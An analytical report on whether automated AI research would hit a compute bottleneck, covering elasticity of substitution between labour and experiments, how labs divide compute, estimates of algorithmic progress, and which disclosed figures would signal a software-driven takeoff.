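Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers from leading AI companies in March 2024. They considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour would grow 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its recent rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already backed up waiting for chips. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

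In the production model with a = 0.5, the five researchers' estimates of a 2-fold to 20-fold speedup from 900 times the labour correspond to an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.93, and every value in that range implies a ceiling. If compute's weight is two thirds, the same estimates correspond to 0.64 to 1.15, which includes values that imply no ceiling. The estimates therefore would not settle whether a hard limit exists, even if they were exactly right. The researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they mainly represent people who expect fast progress.

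The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. In a survey Davidson mentions, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. In the production model with a = 0.5, six times the output would take 36 times as much labour at an elasticity of 1, and at 0.7 no amount of ordinary labour would be enough.

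Cunningham and colleagues use staff surveys differently, without estimating the elasticity of substitution. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, short of the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, but a compute bottleneck would reduce it.

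Labs could collect better evidence themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes. OpenAI's August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were not an equivalent test, because they left total compute almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, using AI agents instead of people to keep the cost down. They say it would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

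That last survey would be better evidence of today's budget shares than of a ceiling on output. With a = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2, and no manager could estimate the effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred would make output 2, 10 or 30 times as high, respectively. A lab couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another, with the same chips for experiments, and compare their results.

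## How a lab would divide its compute if AI did the research

When AI makes research labour cheaper, a lab that wants the most research for its money will change its spending on labour and experiments. Whether labour's share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Labs' budgets could therefore provide evidence about this elasticity even without a controlled trial.

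### The cheapest mix of labour and experiments

Whitfill and Wu split a lab's decision into two parts. The lab first decides how much research it wants and how much compute to use for training models and serving customers. It then looks for the cheapest combination of labour and experiments that will produce that much research.

In the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much research as the last dollar spent on experiments. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. In the production model, where L is labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight of compute, this condition is:

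(1 − a) × L^(r − 1) ÷ w = a × K^(r − 1) ÷ p

Here w is the price of a unit of labour and p the price of a unit of experiment compute. With s for the elasticity, r − 1 equals −1 ÷ s. Solving for L ÷ K and multiplying by w ÷ p gives the ratio of the two bills:

labour spending ÷ experiment spending = ((1 − a) ÷ a)^s × (w ÷ p)^(1 − s)

Suppose that a lab spends $1 on labour for every $2 on experiments, close to OpenAI's estimated ratio in 2025, and that AI then makes labour 100 times cheaper relative to experiments.

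| Elasticity | Labour per unit of experiments | Labour spending ÷ experiment spending | Labour's share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | falls 10-fold | 5% |
| 0.83 | 46 times as much | falls 2.2-fold | 19% |
| 1 | 100 times as much | unchanged | 33% |
| 2 | 10,000 times as much | rises 100-fold | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour soon has too few experiments to work with, so the lab spends most of the savings on experiments. With the same total budget, it gets 14 times as much labour and 1.4 times as many experiments. At an elasticity of 2, it buys 294 times as much labour and cuts its experiments by 97%. A lab in a compute bottleneck would still employ far more AI researchers than it had people, though they would take up little of its budget. An observer therefore could not tell whether there is a bottleneck by counting agents or the hours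 they work.

In the row for 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range, even a hundredfold fall in the price of labour would only about halve the ratio. A change in how the lab classifies its spending could have the same effect, so the test would be hard to carry out in practice.

### When labour and experiments use the same chips

Once AI does all the research, labour and experiments both use chip-hours. Cheaper chips then lower the price of both by the same proportion, so the price of labour relative to experiments stays the same. It falls only if agents need fewer chip-hours for a piece of work while experiments need as many as before.

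Better algorithms may not have that effect. If they halve the compute needed for both an agent's work and an experiment, the lab's split between the two stays the same at any elasticity. Agents' work takes less compute relative to experiments only if the experiments that matter are those near the size of the lab's largest models, because the compute needed for those experiments doesn't fall.

Better research judgement has the opposite effect. The best model in *TasteVal* got 2.3 times as much from each chip-hour of experiments, which in effect makes experiments 2.3 times cheaper. If labour also becomes 100 times cheaper, its price relative to experiments falls only 43-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of labour spending to experiment spending then falls 6.6-fold, compared with 10-fold if judgement doesn't improve.

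Nobody has a good estimate of how fast agents are becoming cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Without a better estimate, we can't tell whether a small shift in the budget means that the elasticity is near 1 or that the price of agents has hardly changed.

### Counting wages together with agents

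People do all the research at first, so agents' share of compute starts at zero. It rises as agents replace people, whatever the elasticity. The rise by itself shows that a lab is automating its research, but not that AI labour is replacing experiments.

In the next example, a lab again starts with $1 of labour for every $2 of experiments. Midway through automation, labour costs a quarter as much as at the start, and agents account for half of the labour bill. At the end, labour costs a hundredth as much and agents do all of it. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the research budget.

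| Stage | Wages | Agents | Experiments | Agents' share of compute | (Wages + agents) ÷ experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 0 | 67 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Midway, elasticity 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 11% | 0.25 |
| End, elasticity 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Midway, elasticity 2 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 50% | 2 |
| End, elasticity 2 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 98% | 50 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, agents' share of compute rises to 11% and then falls to 5%, so the rise alone could wrongly suggest that AI labour is displacing experiments. The ratio of combined spending on wages and agents to spending on experiments is a clearer measure, because it falls throughout at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises throughout at 2.

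Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that labs report compute as a share of all research and development spending. They expect this share to rise as AI takes over work from people. In the example, it ends at 100% with either elasticity, so it is useful for tracking automation but not for detecting a bottleneck. They also propose reporting how labs divide their compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers. Those figures and the wage bill would be nearly enough to calculate the ratio of spending on wages and agents to spending on experiments.

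This calculation should count agents at what they cost the lab to run, not at list prices. It should group the experiments that agents launch with the other experiments, and leave out internal inference for sales or legal work.

Wages may not fall smoothly either. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since AI makes people more productive, and headcount could even rise while some work still needs a person. *Efficiency vs Capability* models this by letting AI perform only some research tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. If a lab can hire people and run agents at given prices, the cheapest mix in that model is:

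agent spending ÷ wages = (α ÷ (1 − α)) × (agent price ÷ wage)^0.39

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If agents become 100 times cheaper but can't do anything new, the bill for them falls sixfold relative to wages. If their price stays the same but the share of tasks they can do rises from half to 95%, the bill rises 19-fold relative to wages. The bill therefore depends on both what agents can do and their price, which is another reason to add wages to it.

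Budgets from 2025, before agents cost much, give a rough starting point. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's staff costs at $48 million for the first nine months of the year, or 0.34 times its spending on development compute. Z.ai's staff costs were $72 million in the first half, or 0.39 times its development compute. Excluding the estimated compute for final training runs raises these ratios to about 0.44 and 0.45. Both companies' ratios overstate research labour because they include all staff. OpenAI's ratio is 0.55, based on estimates of $4.6 billion for research staff and $8.3 billion for development compute. Leaked figures for Anthropic leave at most $2.9 billion for all non-compute spending, including staff, so its ratio is at most 0.71.

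### The AI 2027 forecast

The most detailed public forecast of how a lab would divide its compute comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess". It describes a leading company modelled on OpenAI:

| Share of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
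|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean puts experiments at only 4% of compute in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is two thirds. Much of the difference comes from how they define experiments. Epoch AI includes synthetic data and the training of unreleased models, but Dean lists synthetic data separately and counts unreleased models under training runs. Dean's 40% for training runs also seems too high for the runs described. A pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on as many chips for two and a half months, would use 22% of a year's compute on a fleet that averaged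 250,000 chips. If the other 18 points are counted as trials and added to synthetic data and research experiments, Dean's figure for experiments rises to 42%.

Dean forecasts that in 2027 the share of compute for running AI researchers will stop rising at 6%, while the share for experiments will grow to 35%. Dean's reason is that a larger share for AI researchers would leave the lab with abundant labour but too little compute for experiments. The ratio of compute for AI researchers to compute for experiments rises from 0.25 in 2024 to 0.67 in 2026, then falls to 0.17 by late 2027. The example with an elasticity of 0.5 shows the same rise and fall.

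The rise disappears when wages are included. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. By Dean's figures, it spent another $54 million running AI researchers and $216 million on experiments, so labour, including AI researchers, cost 3.5 times as much as experiments. In the last quarter of 2027, Dean's lab spends $2.7 billion on AI researchers and almost $16 billion on experiments. Even with a wage bill of $5 billion for that quarter, labour would cost only about half as much as experiments.

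The forecast's numbers imply an elasticity below 1. During 2027, AI researchers become far more capable, which makes research labour cheaper, yet spending on them falls 2.5-fold relative to spending on experiments. That would happen if the price of labour fell about 6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 100-fold at 0.8. At an elasticity of 1 or above, cheaper labour could not produce this fall in relative spending. However, Dean assumed a bottleneck when dividing the compute, so the forecast is not evidence that one exists.

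AI 2027 nevertheless describes explosive progress. In the scenario, 6% of the lab's compute runs 600,000 copies of a superintelligent AI by late 2027, and research goes 2,000 times faster. A bottleneck doesn't prevent this partly because compute for experiments grows, from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in 2024 to about 1 million in early 2027 and 5 million late that year. The scenario also assumes that the AI's better judgement gets more out of each experiment.

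### Would experiments still cost several times more than agents?

In an online discussion of automated AI research, one participant expected labs to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference for the AI researchers. In the participant's calculation, each researcher had 2,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour each, the GPUs would cost $35 million a year, far more than running the AI.

The calculation works for a small research staff, but a lab with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could not give each one 2,000 GPUs. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, each AI researcher has the equivalent of about nine H100s for experiments and uses one and a half for its own thinking. Experiments therefore use nearly six times as much compute as the researchers' thinking. This is close to the five-to-one guess, but only by coincidence, because the forecast gives each researcher less than 1/200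 as many chips for experiments.

The ratio also depends on how much each AI researcher should think. The same participant expected experiments to use even more compute, relative to inference, if long thinking turned out not to matter much. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether long thinking matters by running Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep generating tokens until it reached 200,000 or the current experiment finished. Its compute multiplier rose with the number of tokens it generated. In the fourth setting, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment.

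A lab can therefore get more out of the same chips by spending more on labour. The result doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1, though, because extra labour helps at any elasticity above zero. Whether it is above 1 depends on how quickly the gains shrink as the model keeps thinking, and four settings of one model are too few to measure that well.

Thinking would also cost much less relative to a lab's large runs than to the study's small experiments. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, a block of 200,000 tokens costs $4, as much as two hours on an H100. Twenty such blocks would cost as much as the 40-hour experiment budget for one of the study's tasks. A large trial on 1,000 H100s for a day costs $48,000, as much as 12,000 blocks, so saving even a small part of the trial could pay for a lot of thinking. If large runs use most of the experiment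 compute, as they did in the Moshi project, a lab could spend heavily on thinking for each experiment while agents used only a small share of its budget.

### Forecast and disclosed budgets

We can check parts of Dean's forecast against later disclosures. The figure for OpenAI's 2025 fleet is an average calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. The spending rows show two forecasts because Dean gives different totals in two tables.

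| | Dean's forecast | Later disclosures and estimates for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average fleet in 2025, in H100 equivalents | 1 million | 0.9 to 1.0 million |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5bn or $16bn | $16.3bn |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30bn or $40bn | about $50bn, projected in May |
| Customers' share, 2025 | 30% | about 50% |
| Customers' share, 2026 | 28% | 35% to 50% |
| AI researchers' share, 2026 | 4% | 0.5% to 4% in August, 3.5% to 8% in October |
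| Monitoring, relative to the inference it covers | 5% | about 20% |

Dean's forecast was close on the size of the fleet, though the world's supply of AI compute tripled in 2025 instead of growing 2.25-fold as he expected. It was less accurate about customers, who used a much larger share of OpenAI's compute than he forecast. AI 2027 expects the leading lab to hold back its best models in 2027 and use the chips for research. OpenAI's plan for 2026 also moves compute towards development, but development starts with a smaller share than in the forecast.

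Monitoring agents also took more compute than Dean assumed. His forecast assumes that a model using a tenth as much compute as the monitored one checks half of all text, so monitoring takes 5% as much compute as the inference it covers. OpenAI's figure is about four times as high. If running AI researchers took 6% of a lab's compute, monitoring them would take another 1.2% instead of 0.3%. The compute used for monitoring belongs with research labour, so counting only the agents' own tokens understates how much compute that labour takes.

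Dean's 4% for running AI researchers in 2026 is in line with the rough estimates for OpenAI. EconoTimes gives a higher figure for AI-driven research at Anthropic, 12% of development compute, but this may refer to something else or include the experiments that agents launched.

OpenAI's spending in October also fits the five-to-one guess. If the $32 billion it planned to spend on training in 2026 includes its research agents, it was spending 7 to 18 times as much on the rest of development as on the agents. If agent use kept growing at the same pace, the ratio would fall below five between late October 2026 and late January 2027. Even a ratio below five would not yet disprove the guess, because it was about a time when AI could do all the research.

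OpenAI's spending on research wages and agents probably fell relative to its spending on other development compute in 2026. To keep the 2025 ratio of 0.55, research pay would have had to rise at least 2.6-fold, even if agents had run at their October level all year. Since agents have made labour cheaper, a fall would fit an elasticity below 1. But it could also reflect the great deal of money OpenAI raised, which it could spend on chips faster than on hiring researchers. The $32 billion is also a planned figure and includes final training runs.

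Dean forecasts that experiments will grow from 6% of compute in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, which is the part of the forecast that matters most for the dispute over a bottleneck. No lab has published the share of compute it uses for experiments separately from agents and final runs. Chan and colleagues think labs could produce such a breakdown fairly easily, because labs already track their compute closely to control costs and plan capacity. But they rate the breakdown as highly sensitive, since it would show competitors how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it.

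## Which shifts in allocation would signal a software-driven takeoff

If AI began to speed up its own development, labs would probably change how they divide their compute. Most of these changes would be hard to interpret, because labs could make them for other reasons, and a compute bottleneck could also cause some of them.

| Shift | In a software-driven takeoff | In a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
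| AI labour's share of development compute | Rises, and may keep rising after agents have replaced most human researchers | Rises at first, then levels off or falls |
| Capacity or the best models withheld from customers | Likely, for agents and experiments | Likely, mainly for experiments |
| More but smaller experiments | Small trials take over much of the compute | Small trials multiply, but large runs still use most of the compute |
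| Final runs' share of development compute | Could fall or rise | Could fall or rise |
| Algorithmic progress while experiment compute stays flat | Keeps accelerating | Speeds up a little at most, then levels off |

### Reading each shift

AI labour's share of research compute has already risen steeply. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which reported that internal coding inference's share had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. Both sides expect it to grow from such a low base as agents take over work from people. Spare chips or extra monitoring of agents could also raise it.

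The ratio of spending on wages and agents to spending on experiments would be more informative, if labs published all three amounts. If the ratio rose while agents got cheaper, that would suggest that labour is replacing experiments. If it fell, that would suggest an elasticity of substitution below 1, but it would not rule out a takeoff, since AI 2027 forecasts both a fall and a takeoff.

A lab might move chips from customers to research because it expects a takeoff, or because it is short of compute for experiments. In the main calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the compute used for capability research. If a lab splits its compute evenly between customers and capability research, moving a fifth of the customers' chips to research increases research compute by 20% and the pace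 by about 10%. Moving all of them increases the pace by 41% but leaves the lab with nothing to sell. Few labs would go that far unless they expected faster progress now to bring still faster progress later, or feared that a rival would get ahead.

Labs also hold models back for safety testing, or because the models cost too much to serve. Outsiders can see waiting lists, usage limits and price rises. They would need to know how long labs keep finished models internal and how they use the freed chips to identify the cause of these changes.

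A count of experiments, such as OpenAI's record in August, means little without their sizes. Better data would show how much compute goes to experiments of each size, with size measured relative to the lab's largest training run, and how often results from small experiments hold up in large models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models of two designs, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's models, and an older one called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A lab that ran only the smaller trial would have chosen the right design but underestimated its advantage fourfold. Small trials can also overstate a change's benefit. The article quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes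 look good at small scale but not at large scale.

The share of final runs is the weakest of the five signals. It can fall because a lab has found a cheaper training recipe, as with GPT-5, but also because the lab releases models less often or trains small models on the outputs of large ones. A takeoff could even raise it, if new algorithms work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

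C = min(A, T) × T

With training compute (T) at 100, raising algorithm quality (A) from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvement in the algorithms adds nothing until the lab trains with more compute, so a lab with excellent algorithms would want larger final runs. To detect this shift, outsiders would need to know the FLOP used in each final run, including the FLOP used to train any larger model that supplied its data.

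Faster algorithmic progress with flat experiment compute would be the best evidence of a takeoff, and it is the only one of the five signals that includes a measure of results. Nobody has had a chance to observe this combination, because the leading labs' compute has been growing quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a person would need, and concludes that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. If a lab's compute growth slowed sharply but its progress did not, that would be evidence against this prediction.

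Even that result could have other explanations. The lab might be using ideas it had already tested, copying rivals that were still running experiments, or buying better training data. The tested ideas would eventually run out, so several quarters of acceleration would be much stronger evidence than one.

### Why allocation needs a measure of output

Managers allocate compute according to what they expect it to achieve, and they can be wrong. A lab might give a third of its chips to agents that contribute little, or keep most of its chips for experiments that agents could have made unnecessary. Outsiders need to compare the allocation with results to tell whether the chips are producing faster progress.

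Staff productivity is a poor measure of those results, because people who agree on how productive staff are can still disagree widely about progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an effect about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making research labour five times as fast would be enough. In the production model with a = 0.5, the elasticity is 0.51 if doubling the pace takes 40 times the labour, and 0.74 if it takes five times the labour.

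According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report also said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This direct estimate is closer to what outsiders need to know, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of how fast its research would have gone without AI.

Work on public code is easier to check. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But this measures software engineering, which may not be what limits research.

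New models' benchmark scores reflect both better algorithms and larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026 with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, but it also came from the largest training run in OpenAI's history. Anthropic's Mythos seemed to mark an acceleration in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of the same model, adds that later models might return to a slower pace once compute returns to trend.

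A better measure holds capability fixed and tracks the compute needed to reach it:

yearly rate = (earlier compute ÷ later compute)^(12 ÷ months between)

If reaching a test score took 10²⁵ FLOP of training at first and 10²⁴ FLOP 18 months later, the compute required fell by a factor of 10^(12 ÷ 18), or about 4.6, per year. A larger training run doesn't raise this rate by itself, because the calculation accounts for the compute used.

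### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers have estimated this rate in several ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. Other researchers, including Ho and colleagues in 2024, fit a statistical model to many language models at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures inference instead of training. It uses the decline in prices for models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to costs, and removes the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware.

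*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four existing estimates, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range from a 2024 study. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates what the rate would be if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the ranges in the table are 80% to 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | What it covers |
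|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 1.9× | not given | Training at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | Inference and training, pooled |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | Inference, at a fixed score on science questions |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | Mostly pretraining |
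| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | not given | 2× to 6× | Algorithmic efficiency in general |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× | Mostly pretraining |

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, cites three sources whose figures imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another measures inference.

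The uncertainty is so large mainly because labs rarely publish their training compute, especially since 2024. Many fitted lines therefore go through only a few models, and a single pair can give an absurd result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, over a year.

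Statistical models have problems too. One assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of its estimate. Distillation also makes progress look faster. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the original.

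*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that could help with monitoring. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, while the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If pretraining were becoming three times as efficient every year, the other limits would probably rise too, although some of those benchmarks may leave too little room for improvement to show it.

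The efficiency gains most relevant to a software-driven takeoff are those a lab could sustain without more training compute. Forethought's figure for fixed compute implies that efficiency doubles about every 13 months, compared with every 8 months in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which labs can't repeat. Progress through better data may depend less on scale, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the recent gain.

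A takeoff occurs in 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. However, the model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether the rate matters more than the elasticity between labour and experiments.

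### Two invented labs

In the following example, two labs divide their development compute the same way for five quarters, and neither adds chips. The allocation columns show percentages. Each lab also measures how much compute it needs to train a model to a fixed score, indexed to 100 at the start. "Halving time" is the number of months that amount would take to halve at that quarter's pace.

| Quarter | Agents | Experiments | Final runs | Lab A: compute needed | Lab A: halving time | Lab B: compute needed | Lab B: halving time |
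|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 78 | 20 | 76 | 7.6 | 76 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 76 | 20 | 55 | 6.4 | 59 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 73 | 19 | 36 | 4.9 | 47 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 70 | 18 | 20 | 3.5 | 38 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 67 | 17 | 9 | 2.6 | 31 | 10.2 |

Judging by compute allocation alone, both labs could be heading for a takeoff. The share of compute used by agents has grown eightfold, and the shares used for experiments and final training runs have fallen.

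Lab A's results support that reading. Its progress was 2.9 times as fast in the fifth quarter as in the first, with 14% less compute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7 and compute's weight is two thirds, the production model limits progress to 2.6 times the initial pace. Lab A has exceeded that limit, so either labour replaces experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.7 implies, or the agents are choosing better experiments.

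The timing suggests a feedback loop. In the second quarter, agents' compute doubled and progress became 18% faster. In the fifth, their compute grew by only a third, but progress became 36% faster. Each addition to the agents' compute had a larger effect than before, as one would expect if the agents were improving. A further test would be to hold their compute constant for two quarters and see whether progress keeps accelerating, as it would in a takeoff.

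Lab B has eight times as much compute for agents, but its progress has slowed by 26%. The loss of experiments can't explain the whole slowdown, because in the production model a 14% cut in experiments slows progress by at most 14%, even with no extra labour. Ideas may also have become harder to find. The series fits a compute bottleneck, but progress could also slow like this if people had no time to use what the agents produced. Lab B could test which constraint applies by moving chips from agents back to experiments. If progress recovered, compute would be the more likely constraint.

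Real measurements would be noisier. In the third quarter, the labs need 36 and 47 units of compute, so a 30% error in estimating training compute would hide the difference. Outside estimates are often less accurate than that, so an outsider might not be able to tell the labs apart until the fourth or fifth quarter. Labs also take time to release a model that uses an improvement they have found.

A lab could do better by training test models to the same score at regular intervals. It should use at least two model sizes, since some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency estimates at several scales.

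### False signals

Progress often accelerates after a lab adds chips, so acceleration alone doesn't show that a takeoff is software-driven. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compute doubles every six months and better AI improves research. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of its scale and only about 3 more to reach the top. More chips and better research both contribute to this acceleration. Under the model's square-root rule, tripling research compute makes progress 73% faster, so only a larger speedup after a tripling would need another explanation.

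Price changes can shift a lab's budget even when its research stays the same. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become ten times as expensive. If a lab spends $1 on wages for every $2 on experiments, that increase would raise experiments from 67% to 95% of the research budget with no extra experiments. This would look like a tightening bottleneck, but reporting chip-hours alongside dollars would show that only the price had changed. Falling prices for AI models can also mislead, since fiercer competition lowers them even when the technology hasn't improved.

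A lab can also change its categories, for example by counting agent-launched experiments as AI research labour. Publishing one quarter's figures under both definitions would keep readers from mistaking the new categories for a shift in allocation.

A lab's experiment compute can look flat while it is growing if the lab rents some of its capacity. For example, a lab might rent chips to serve customers and move its own chips to research. Outsiders should therefore count all the compute a lab uses, whoever owns it.

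Pressure from customers also affects the shares, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. Weak sales could have the opposite effect by leaving spare chips for research. Changes in demand affect the number of chip-hours spent on experiments less than they affect the share.

### Who wants labs to publish the figures

Anthropic, with its three measurements, and OpenAI both favour publication in principle. OpenAI goes further, arguing that the law should require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, but it doesn't specify that this should include a breakdown of compute.

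Cunningham and colleagues make the most detailed request for data, asking labs for the training compute of models released since 2024, total research spending, and the shares of that spending that go to people, data, experiments and inference for research. They also want a price index for these inputs, so that outsiders can tell a larger research effort from a more expensive one. The job-by-job records of GPU-hours that Dean and Larsen propose would supply much of the compute data.

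The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that companies share information about trends in automated AI research. It also wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the rules for how models should behave, but it doesn't list compute allocation among these requirements. IFP proposes giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which could help the center interpret what companies publish.

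Some employees want governments to go beyond disclosure. Clark reports that about 1,300 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. An agreement on pace would probably require a way to check how labs use their compute.

The existing requirements appear weak. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the public relied almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for information about the automation of AI research. New transparency laws had come into force but did not focus on indicators of this automation. In September, OpenAI promised to keep reporting "even without such a requirement", which implies it knew of no law obliging it to. Disclosures under securities rules have so far revealed Anthropic's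 total compute costs but not how it divides them.

That leaves voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. Either company could abandon its commitment or change its definitions, and a lab has the most reason to stop publishing when the figures become alarming.

### Secrecy and gaming

Labs' main objection to publishing detailed figures is that they would help competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. OpenAI says it will balance transparency against security and proprietary information. Efficiency figures are sensitive too, because rivals who saw an unusually fast improvement would know there was something worth finding.

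Labs could reduce this risk by publishing index numbers. Lab A could report that its index of compute needed had fallen from 100 to 76 without revealing the FLOP, the model's design or what caused the improvement. It could publish a quarter late and give the underlying records to evaluators. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a compute report would need the same information to know how much they were taking on trust.

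Gaming of these measures may be harder to prevent. A company selling shares may want its research to look highly automated, while one that fears regulation may want the opposite. Either could get the result it wants by choosing which jobs count as AI-led. Measures of output can be gamed too. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests Anthropic may have tuned its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own capability scores look better than independent ones. A lab could also train a small model on a large one's outputs and report only the small model's compute.

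Independent evaluators could choose the test and keep its questions secret, count the compute used by any teacher model, and compare a random sample of jobs with the lab's records. But a lab that wanted to hide a takeoff could still leave its best internal model out of the measurements, so evaluators would need access to every model the lab's researchers use, including those it never plans to release.
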